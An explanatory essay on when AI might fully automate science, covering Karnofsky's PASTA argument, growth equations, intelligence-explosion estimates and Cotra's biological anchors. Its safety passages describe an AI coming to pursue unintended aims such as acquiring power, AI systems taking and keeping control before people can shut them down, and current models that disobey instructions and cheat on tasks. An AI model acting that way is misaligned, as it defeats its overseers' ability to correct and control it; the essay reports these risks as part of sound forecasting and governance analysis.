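# When AI might automate science and technology, and how the uncertainty bears on deciding when to deploy it

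## What is claimed, and why the date matters

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on the world would be comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Much of the writing about it concerns one way it could come about: full research automation, meaning AI that can do essentially all the human work that progress in science and technology requires. Nobody has built such a system, and nobody knows when it will become possible or how hard it will be to make safe. Someone, most likely a company and perhaps under government supervision, would have to decide when to deploy it, and this uncertainty would carry over into that decision.

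Holden Karnofsky put the forecasting half together in 2021, in a series of posts on his blog Cold Takes. He had earlier co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. In *The Most Important Century* (2021), on Cold Takes, he says that research by Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team helped to convince him. Open Philanthropy published the main reports in 2020 and 2021. One estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system. Others covered the long history of economic growth, whether AI could make growth explosive, and how to choose a probability when there is hardly any track record. In the roadmap to the series, Karnofsky says that no expert consensus supported or contradicted his claims, because no field of experts studied the question. He uses the term "deployment problem"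 for the choice a developer would face once the system existed.

### Four premises

The argument as a whole needs four premises.

1. People could build full research automation this century.
2. Such a system would speed up science and technology greatly.
3. Making it safe is a technical problem of unknown difficulty.
4. Deployment, which means putting the system to use at scale, is hard to undo.

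Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) sketches how people could automate science and technology with ordinary machine learning, in which engineers train a system by trial and error instead of writing out instructions for it. They might train one AI to write papers, another to criticise blueprints, another to judge whether a paper contains a mistake, and later a "manager" AI to share out the work. Different firms would build these for their own commercial reasons. At some point the collection could do everything in research that used to need a person. Karnofsky calls the result PASTA, a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, whether it is a single system or a collection. If it is a collection, it may have no clear arrival date.

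The speed-up comes from a feedback loop. Innovation today depends on human minds, whose number grows slowly. AI systems that can do research could also find cheaper ways to make and run more AI systems, which would then do more research.

The safety premise starts from the fact that engineers understand little about the systems they train. Karnofsky's example is AlphaZero, which mastered chess by playing against itself. Someone who inspects it to learn why it made a move will find a vast set of numbers giving the strengths of connections between artificial neurons, not a rule like "control the centre of the board". Training selects for results, and several aims can produce the same results. If a research system gets a positive training signal whenever it advances technology, and advancing technology usually brings more electric power under its control, it might come to aim at electric power.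 While the system is weak, both aims lead to the same behaviour, so its designers could miss the difference until it had become quite powerful.

Alignment is the work of preventing this by making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers intend, even when it is far more capable than they are. Nobody can say with authority how hard that is. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grant-making on AI governance, had spent hundreds of hours discussing strategy with other veterans of the field when he wrote *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021). He reported very little consensus among them on whether anyone could robustly align a broadly superhuman system built by roughly current methods, and they also disagreed on whether slower AI progress would lower the risk.

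Karnofsky's case for irreversibility is the most speculative part. He argues that whoever directs the expansion following an explosion in technology might fix the values of later societies for a very long time, and he lists this "lock-in" among the weak points of his series. A plainer reason to expect irreversibility is that people can copy software and cannot un-publish an invention. A reason to doubt it is that today's AI systems depend on people for chips and electricity. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed in January 2026 to watch for a "self-sufficient AI population", one that could go on copying itself if every human died. It would need robots to maintain power stations, mine quartz and run chip factories, and Cotra says that AI systems clearly lack such abilities today. But she also thinks it plausible that AI systems could take and keep control while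 people still did key physical work for them, in which case people would lose the chance to shut them down well before the systems became self-sufficient.

If any one of these premises were false, there would be little question about when to deploy. If nobody can build the system, there is nothing to deploy. If it would barely speed up research, launching it a few years early or late makes little difference. If alignment were known to be easy, the developer should launch at once, and if it were known to be impossible, the developer should never launch; a year's delay would not help in either case. And if deployment were easy to reverse, the developer could launch the system, monitor it, and withdraw it when something went wrong, as firms do with a faulty website update.

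Giving the premises some weight is a much weaker position than believing them. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Cold Takes, 2021), Karnofsky states his view as a chain of conditional probabilities, and the same can be done here with invented numbers. If a person gives each of the four premises a 50% chance, supposing the earlier ones true, the chance that all four are true is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. That is a lot for an irreversible choice. At 80% each the result is 41%, so someone who finds every premise quite likely should still think the conclusion less likely than not.

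### Which milestone?

A date needs an event to be the date of, and writers on AI use several. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI by its consequences. He then listed three kinds of system that would probably qualify:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, where that technology goes on to drive a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution;
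- AI that could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks making up most full-time jobs in the world of 2016 or more than half of all wages;
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives such a transition by itself.

Full research automation belongs with the first of these. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is defined by ability compared with people. OpenAI's definition, which Cotra quotes, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "High-level machine intelligence" is more ambiguous, because two well-known surveys define it differently. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defined it as AI that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines it as unaided machines that can accomplish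 every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI could meet the 2016 definition decades before it meets the 2023 one.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) observe in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that the older terms all focus concern on human-like or very general systems. Karnofsky avoids the term AGI because a narrower system might be enough to transform society.

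Suppose an AI writes all the world's software but cannot run a laboratory. Because much of AI research is programming, this system might speed up AI development a good deal, and depending on what followed, historians might later judge it to have been transformative. It would not fully automate research, because people would still have to synthesise and test any drug it proposed. If robots good enough for laboratory work arrived eight years later, research would then be fully automated. Plenty of people would still work as nurses, cooks and roofers, though, so "every task" would remain unmet, perhaps for another twelve years. Three forecasters who agreed on all of this could give three dates spread over twenty years, because one was forecasting transformative AI, another full research automation, and the third the automation of every task.

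*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how AI models did on more than 6,000 work tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. All of the tasks were text-based, so the result is evidence about a scientist's desk work but not about lab work.

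The wording of a question also changes the dates experts give. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the AI researchers who answered gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable only by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this sensitivity to framing among the main limitations of expert surveys.

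Karnofsky defines PASTA as AI that could automate more or less everything people now do that is "needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement", but the definition doesn't specify how large the speedup must be. It would cover both a marginal gain and a thousandfold one. A reader who raised this in reply to one of his forecasting posts thought a gradual transition quite likely, with growth staying near its familiar rate throughout. Computers already do the calculations, simulations and illustrations that scientists once did by hand. A scientist from an earlier age might say that most of science is already automated, yet growth has not exploded. Going from 90% to 99% automation could also happen without an explosion in growth.

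The same reader doubted that "transformative" was any better defined. By one common dating, the industrial revolution ran from 1760 to 1840, and the world economy nearly tripled in that time. Between 1940 and 2020 it grew about thirtyfold, and computers contributed to much of that growth. The reader asked whether transformative AI, or at least transformative software, had therefore been here for years.

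Karnofsky conceded that his term was vague and that he would not give it to professional forecasters as a scored question. He still believed that some degree of automation would make science dramatically faster than ever, though he called this neither self-evident nor tightly proven. In *Weak Point in "Most Important Century"* (2021), he also accepted that AI able to do 99% of research might fall far short of AI able to do all of it, for instance if it could design experiments but not carry them out.

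The objection is right about the definition. The word "automate" does not imply a large speed-up, so that claim needs a separate premise. The size of the speed-up also matters for the decision, because it determines how much harm delay would do. Each year of waiting would lead to many avoidable deaths if automated research would bring cures decades sooner, but would do little harm if it would bring them only slightly sooner.

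### Building it and making it safe

Building an AI system that can do research and making that system safe are two different problems, and people who call advanced AI "hard" or "not ready" often don't say which they mean. Progress on the first doesn't necessarily bring progress on the second. AlphaZero, for example, played superb chess even though its designers didn't know how it chose its moves.

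How hard the system is to build determines when the choice of whether to deploy it arises. Convergence Analysis' *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* argues that if transformative AI is a century away, there is plenty of time for research and preparation, but if it is two years away, the world may need drastic action immediately. Extra time helps only to the extent that researchers can do the safety work in advance, and some of that work may have to wait until there is a system to study.

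How much a developer gains by waiting to deploy a system depends on how hard the system is to make safe. Launch risk is the probability that deploying at a given moment leads to irreversible global catastrophe. A hold is a period in which the developer could deploy but deliberately waits. The rate of safety progress is the proportion by which launch risk falls in a year. Suppose launch risk is 20% on the day the system is ready. If a year of further work halves the risk, a one-year hold brings it to 10% and a two-year hold to 5%. If a year's work removes only a twentieth of the risk, the same holds bring it to 19% and about 18%. The developer has good reason to wait in the first case and much less in the second, even though the system is ready on the same day in both.

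So a forecast that the system will come soon is not enough to decide how long to hold it before launch. The difficulty of building it is not reassuring by itself either, because it delays the choice but may not reduce the risk of launching.

### Dates as distributions, and two kinds of deployment

Nobody can name the year, so forecasters give a timeline, a probability distribution over the date when a stated capability arrives. Its median is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 50% likely, and its 80% interval runs from the date by which arrival is 10% likely to the date by which it is 90% likely. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so their interval starts twenty years before their median. An interval may also have no upper end. Karnofsky's 2021 timeline, for example, had about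 a third of its probability on arrival after 2100 or never.

For a decision about deployment, the width of the forecast interval can matter more than the median. Two forecasters might both give 2045 as the median, one with an interval from 2040 to 2050 and the other from 2028 to 2100. The second has to take seriously the possibility of choosing whether to deploy in 2028, with whatever safety methods exist by then.

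A company can deploy an AI system by releasing it to customers or by using it at scale on its own research, without outsiders having to know. For research automation, internal use may well come first because, as Cotra notes, AI companies are already trying aggressively to automate as much of their own research and development as they can. A company that holds back a public release while thousands of copies of the system work on its next model has deployed it in the sense that matters for the feedback loop, and has taken on some of the launch risk.

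A capable AI system may also go partly unused even if nobody has decided to hold it back. Cotra gives the example of people who keep building and maintaining power plants by hand although AI could do the work through robots. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because the industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology. If she is right, a developer that wants a longer delay will have to hold back deployment deliberately.

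## How automated research would speed up science and growth

Growth economists define an idea as any knowledge that lets people produce more from the same labour and materials, such as a better fertiliser or a cheaper way to etch a chip. Firms and governments spend part of the extra output on research, which produces more ideas. The supply of scientists slows this cycle, because each one takes about twenty-five years to raise and train. If machines did the research, the extra output would buy more researchers directly, and research effort could grow as fast as output instead of as fast as population.

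For most of history, population grew with output, because a society with more food could feed more people, who then had more ideas. Tom Davidson used this history in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), one of the Open Philanthropy reports that Karnofsky's series draws on. The feedback loop between output and population weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AIs that do research would restore the loop, because a richer society could run more of them.

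### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones gave the usual equation for this in 1995:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^φ

A is the level of technology and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. R is research effort, which for now means the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. If the exponent λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries; if it is below 1, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if old discoveries mostly serve as tools, as computers do, and negative if people have already made the easy discoveries.

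Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology:

(dA/dt)/A = δ R^λ A^(φ−1)

When φ is below 1, technology grows more and more slowly if the number of researchers stays fixed. It grows at a steady rate only if research effort keeps growing too, and it then grows λ/(1−φ) times as fast as effort. This ratio is called the return to research. If the return is one half, technology rises by about 41%, or half a doubling, each time effort doubles.

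Now let machines do the research. Suppose the stock of computers is fixed and A is the efficiency of AI software. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so R = kA for some constant k, and the growth rate becomes

(dA/dt)/A = δ k^λ A^(λ+φ−1)

If λ + φ exceeds 1, the last exponent is positive, and growth speeds up as technology improves. If the sum is exactly 1, growth is steady, and if it is below 1, growth slows down. With λ = 0.75 and φ = 0.5, every doubling of A raises the growth rate by 19%. If φ is 0 instead, every doubling lowers the growth rate by 16%. As long as φ is below 1, λ + φ exceeds 1 exactly when the return to research exceeds 1.

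### How hard ideas are to find

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues compared the growth of research effort with the growth of its results in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). To double the density of computer chips, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, the productivity of research halved about every 13 years. With λ set to 1, their figures imply a φ of about 0.8 for chip density and about −2.1 for the economy. Chip research would therefore meet the condition for accelerating growth, but research across the economy would fall far short, with a return of about a third.

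That failure matters less than it seems to, because some output can be invested in more machines. Suppose machines do all the work, including building more machines. If A is the level of technology and K is the stock of machines, output is A × K. If people invest a fixed share s of output, K grows at the rate sA, ignoring wear. For example, if they invest a fifth of output and the machines produce a quarter of their own value each year, the stock grows by 5% a year. Once technology has doubled, the stock grows by 10% a year. Growth therefore keeps speeding up as long as new ideas keep coming, even if they are getting harder to find. Davidson's 2021 report relies on models of this kind. He defined explosive growth as growth in world output of 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate, and found that standard models produce it once machines can replace people in nearly all tasks.

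Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, put both loops into one model, with better technology helping research directly and higher output paying for more of it. In a simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, they assumed that software research was fully automated and other sectors only 5% automated. Growth reached a singularity, the point at which the equations give an infinite value, within six years. No real economy could do that, so some assumption would fail first, and it is unclear how fast growth would already be by then.

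For software alone, the estimates of the return to research lie close to the threshold:

- Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), concluded that AI software probably improves faster than the research effort behind it grows, which puts the return above 1.
- Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take it to be about 1. In their figures the efficiency of AI algorithms triples each year, and so do research staff and computing power for experiments.
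- A paper with 22 authors, GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), has higher figures. According to Dong Jing (2026), on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, it cites central estimates from three areas of AI research of about 1.2 to 1.9.

None of these is firm. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, trace the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models. For example, one way to estimate the research effort behind language models is to count published papers on language processing, but this leaves out what the field borrowed from the rest of AI.

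The difference between 1.2 and 1.9 matters a great deal. The table shows three cases calculated from the equation above, assuming that λ is 1, the stock of computers is fixed, AI does all the research, and software efficiency is initially tripling each year.

| Return to research | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Software improvement before progress is ten times as fast | Time until then |
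|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 89% | 1,000,000-fold | 4.9 years |
| 1.5 | 79% | 1,000-fold | 2.5 years |
| 1.9 | 72% | 130-fold | 1.7 years |

At a return of 1 or less, progress never becomes ten times as fast. A faster start would shorten all three times, roughly halving them if efficiency were initially growing tenfold a year, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list. For comparison, the computation needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has fallen about 700-fold since that year. Another gain of that size might be possible, but a millionfold gain is harder to believe, and nobody knows where the limit is. The philosopher David Thorstad objects to this kind of extrapolation in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that predictions of runaway self-improvement rest on growth assumptions that their defenders have not supported well enough.

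The equation also treats improvement as continuous, but in practice a developer has to train each new system before it can help to build the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. If every generation took three months, there would be only four in a year, so the total gain would be finite however large the gain from each. Growth could still be faster than exponential, a possibility Ord considers neglected.

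### Weak links

So far we have assumed that machines do all of the research. Suppose instead that a project takes 100 days, and that AI speeds up 90 days' worth of the work a hundredfold but can't speed up the other 10. The 90 days shrink to 0.9, so the project takes 10.9 days and goes about 9 times as fast. Speeding up the same work a millionfold would make the project only about 10 times as fast. If AI can't speed up half of the work, the project can never go more than twice as fast. A step that limits the speed of the whole project because AI doesn't speed it up is called a weak link.

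Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones gave the argument a general form in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model production consists of many tasks, people or machines perform each one, and plenty of one task only partly makes up for a shortage of another. Growth can explode if AI takes over every task in producing both goods and ideas, but bottlenecks may hold it back until then. In the notation that Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use for such a model,

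Y = (Σ α_i Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output, Y_i is the amount of task i done, and α_i is the task's weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, so output stays finite even if all tasks but one are done in unlimited amounts. With σ = 0.5, weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and speeds of 100 and 1, the formula reproduces the 100-day project.

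The speed-up depends heavily on σ. For the same project, it would be 63-fold if σ were 1, but there would be almost none if σ were close to zero. Infinitely fast AI would give a speed-up of at most 10-fold at σ = 0.5 and 10,000-fold at σ = 0.8. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for how well capital and labour replace each other in production overall. The value for research is largely unknown. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well researchers and computing power for experiments replace each other in AI development, but Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, call the findings inconclusive.

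Jones and Tonetti apply their model to American history. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, 87% of the growth in private business productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Weak links limit the gains from better machines for the same tasks, so most of the growth came from automating more tasks. In their simulations of the future, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

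They warn that their paper is a draft and its numbers may change. They also describe as a "heroic measurement" the step in which they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year. A bigger limitation here is that the slow scenario assumes automation will spread at its historical pace. Someone who expects AI to do all of a scientist's work by 2040 has already rejected that assumption. The slow scenario is therefore partly an argument that full research automation is far off, and only partly one about its effects.

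Critics of the paper emphasize this. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to how seriously economists take weak links. The Bayesian Investor blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) says that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario Jones and Tonetti consider. The blogger expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come earlier than they allow for.

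### Trials, instruments and rules

Thinking faster doesn't shorten some steps in the laboratory sciences. Cells take time to divide. A trial of a drug meant to prevent heart attacks has to run until enough people in the comparison group have had one. Large telescopes and particle accelerators take a decade or more to build, and regulators want evidence from patients before they approve a treatment. Suppose a new drug takes four years in the laboratory and eight in trials and approval. Even if AI cut the laboratory work to nothing, the drug would arrive after eight years instead of twelve, only one and a half times as fast.

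One reply is that this arithmetic measures how long each drug takes, while the pace of medicine also depends on how many drugs are in development. If ten times as many good candidates entered trials, ten times as many treatments could emerge after the first eight years, even if each trial took as long as it does now. The trials would need more patients and clinics, so those would become the weak link.

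AI could also choose experiments better. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better predictions raised the success rate from one in ten to one in two, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs. AI could also make some experiments unnecessary. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has replaced a lot of slow laboratory work. Simulation works less well where data are scarce, as they are for whole human bodies. Researchers can sometimes replace a slow method with a faster one, such as measuring an early blood marker in a trial instead of counting deaths, but then someone has to show that the marker predicts deaths.

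Rules are a different kind of weak link, because people can change them. In 2020 companies took Covid vaccines from a published genetic sequence to authorisation in under a year, with governments paying for production in advance. But the trials were also quick because infections were common during the epidemic, and trials for slower diseases would still take longer even if the rules changed.

All this makes a thousandfold speed-up in medicine implausible for a long time, though a fivefold or tenfold one is still possible. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect a roughly tenfold speed-up for technology in general, or a century of progress in a decade, once AI meaningfully substitutes for human researchers. They expect this even if AI does not improve its own software and computing power stops growing. For the 100-day project at σ = 0.5, a tenfold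 speed-up would require AI to speed up at least nine tenths of the work.

Weak links delay the benefits of deploying AI, so less is lost by waiting, but they don't delay the dangers equally. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that when a chain depends on its weakest link, damage to a single link can do great harm. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering could leave most of medicine waiting for trials, yet someone could still use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

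### Slow diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a broader reason to expect slow change. They separate progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations, which have to change how they work. Each stage has its own pace. Their best-known example is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they just replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes can kill people, because developers have to learn from real use in small, careful steps, as makers of self-driving cars have done.

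If they are right, deployment looks more like thousands of separate decisions over decades, many of them reversible, than like one launch. Survey evidence so far fits their view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

However, unlike electric motors, AI that could do all of an engineer's work could help plan the changes needed to adopt it. A firm could also give it the same computer and email account as a new employee, without rebuilding anything. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that AI reliable enough to trust with this work will take a long time to develop. The survey can't show which position is right, because it measured the effects of systems that fall well short of full research automation.

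Slow diffusion through the wider economy is also weak evidence of slow adoption in an AI company's own research, where the developer and the user are the same firm. Cotra expects a delay of at most a couple of years there. If AI capability exploded before the wider economy changed, the decision about when to deploy would come while output figures still looked ordinary. Local politics could still hinder AI research, because it needs data centres, and opponents in the United States stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

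### How strong the loop is now

AI research has fewer physical weak links than medicine. A researcher can run new code at once and often learns within hours whether it worked. But computing power could still limit progress. About 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs, and AI researchers who think faster would still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Good training data may also run short, and some software improvements may help only on larger machines, so they would have to wait for more chips.

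Cunningham, an economist at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and eight co-authors tried to put a number on the whole loop. They ask when progress in AI would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power, and they call this self-sustaining acceleration. The simple equation above assumed that research effort rises in proportion to A. They break that assumption into pieces that someone could measure, and the loop is self-sustaining if

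(return to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of AI capability) × (gain in capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. They set the return to research at 1. Past models suggest a value of 6.5 for the last term, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The middle term then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least about 15% more productive. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two successive models from the AI company Anthropic.

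There is little evidence of how much AI has actually raised researchers' productivity. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's technical staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the 15% needed for the acceleration to sustain itself. At that rate, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency has made research perhaps one and a half times as productive, but it would have to make research twice as productive to reach the threshold.

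Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, since it comes from people judging their own work. Labour is also only one input to research, so a gain in people's productivity overstates the overall gain in research. For both reasons, the true number is probably below 9%.

Other considerations point the opposite way. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and newer models probably add more per point than older ones did. If the first three quarters of the progress had made little difference and a threefold gain had come in the last four points, the recent figure would be far above 15%. The threshold also depends on the return to research. It falls to about 10% if the return is 1.5 instead of 1, and to about 8%, already below the 9%, if the return is 1.9, the top of the range in the 22-author paper. So the conclusion that AI progress has not become self-sustaining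 depends on a return of 1, which is uncertain. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

The loop could also close for some abilities but not others. AI may become excellent at making training code run faster, where a computer can check the result, while people remain better at finding new kinds of algorithm. If a model's total cost is the sum of two processes and AI improves only one, progress speeds up and then stalls, just as the 100-day project could not get below ten days. Or AI may improve rapidly at mathematics and programming but much less at messier work. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration like this is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would still matter greatly to a developer deciding whether to use the system internally, but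 the cures and materials that make delay harmful would arrive much more slowly.

### The 22-author paper

GovAI, an AI governance research centre, lists the 22-author paper as dated 28 September 2026. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean years of AI progress taking place in months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capability becoming infinite in finite time, so progress could easily meet the first definition without meeting the second.

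A few thousand people now work on the most advanced AI systems. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) says that once AI can match a leading expert, a single company could use the computing power it already has to run the equivalent of at least millions more researchers. Their work would improve AI, which would in turn speed up their research. The article estimates that if nothing slowed this process, AI progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

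That estimate is at the fast end of the table above, and it depends on a large assumption, that nothing slows the process. The paper lists several things that could: current models still disobey instructions and cheat on tasks, data and computing power are limited, and training a large model takes three months or more. Ord's point about generation time applies here, because a three-month training run doesn't fit into five weeks. Progress could come that fast only if developers found ways to improve a system without training it afresh, or learned to train much faster. According to Diario TI (2026), *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio desarrollo*, the paper's authors describe their evidence as preliminary, mixed and in places indirect. They don't claim that the explosion has begun, though they think the newest systems are probably getting close to the turning point.

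In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute (training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) would start growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, a forecaster with an unusually good record, gave it an 8% chance. Those forecasts came before most of the growth in AI companies' reported use of AI in their own research.

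The main worry in the 22-author paper is the loss of time. People might have little or no oversight of research done by AI, and they would have less time to notice that a system was pursuing the wrong aims. Small leads could also become decisive. If research moved ten times faster than today, a company six months ahead of its nearest rival would have a lead equal to five years of progress at today's pace. The paper calls for governments to place auditors inside the leading companies and suggests limits on how fast capabilities may grow. It also calls for governments to develop ways to pause before they are needed, because the months in which a pause would matter might be too few to develop them.

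## Forecasts from the computation needed and available

One way to forecast when somebody could build full research automation is to estimate how much computation the training would take and when a developer could afford that much. Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried this in a 2020 draft on "biological anchors". Karnofsky, who summarised the method on Cold Takes, considered it the most informative forecast of transformative AI, with some caveats.

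Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Cotra asked in what year a developer could afford enough FLOP to train a model that would transform the world if people ran many copies of it. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, she defined "transform" as making economic growth ten times as fast, so that the world economy would double every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

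Cotra focused on computation partly because it is easy to count, while data and ideas have no standard unit. It also seemed to be the scarcest of the three. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 summary on which she gave feedback, points out that researchers had proposed many of today's successful methods decades earlier, but that these became competitive only once there was enough computing power to run them.

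### How much computation training would take

The procedure starts from the human brain, the one known example of a general intelligence. Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith estimated how powerful a computer would have to be to do what a brain does at the same speed. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each fires about once a second. If each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP, the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. More complicated computation may happen inside the neurons, but there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so each neuron would have to do about a thousand times as much computation as a synapse to change the total much. Cotra still allowed for an error of a couple of orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

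She guessed that a transformative model built with the methods of 2020 would need about ten times the brain's computing power. It could be somewhat less capable than a person and still be transformative, but engineers' designs are often less efficient than nature's. Cameras, for example, are still worse than eyes on several measures.

AI developers need computation to find the right brain-sized program as well as to run it. Cotra told Filan that forecasters in the 1990s, such as Ray Kurzweil, mostly underestimated how much the search would take. They expected human-level AI once a computer as powerful as a brain became cheap, which gave dates between 2010 and 2030. Cotra instead made six estimates of the computation needed for the search. She calls each estimate an "anchor" and weighted it by the probability that it is about right.

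| Anchor | What training would resemble | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One person growing up, from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
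| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | The work of all our ancestors' brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10% of the weight is for the possibility that all six figures are far too low.

A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 10^24 FLOP in 32 years, which is about 10^9 seconds. Cotra put the median of the lifetime anchor far above that, because machine-learning systems had always needed much more practice than people to learn a task. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the brain of a nematode, a tiny worm. A total of 10^41 FLOP over 1.2 billion years is only a few thousand FLOP per second for each animal.

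The three horizon anchors carry most of the weight, and their cost is a product of three numbers:

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the computation the model does to process as much data as a person processes in one second. D is the number of data points it needs, which Cotra extrapolated from smaller networks. H is the effective horizon length, or how many of those seconds pass before the model gets useful feedback. A language model gets feedback on its prediction of the next word almost at once. A system learning the video game StarCraft may have to play for ten minutes before the game is won or lost, and a student may work on a mathematics problem for an hour before looking up the answer. With F at 10^16, D at 10^14 and H at 100 seconds, training takes 10^32 FLOP. If feedback comes only after 10^5 seconds, a little over a day, it takes 10^35.

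The genome anchor falls between the lifetime and evolution anchors. Training would search for something like the instructions for building a baby's brain, but far more efficiently than evolution did. Cotra gave it a low weight because nobody built models this way and similar attempts had not worked well.

She called the weights the most subjective part of the exercise. When she gave all the anchors equal weight, the chance of transformative AI within 30 years barely changed, but the chance within five or ten years changed a lot. She also lowered the probability of very cheap routes, because if a million dollars had been enough in 2020, somebody would probably have built transformative AI already.

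### When a developer could afford it

Three trends determine how quickly developers approach these totals. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. She expected the largest training run to cost about $1 billion in 2025, and that cost to double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. She based that ceiling on huge state projects such as the Manhattan Project.

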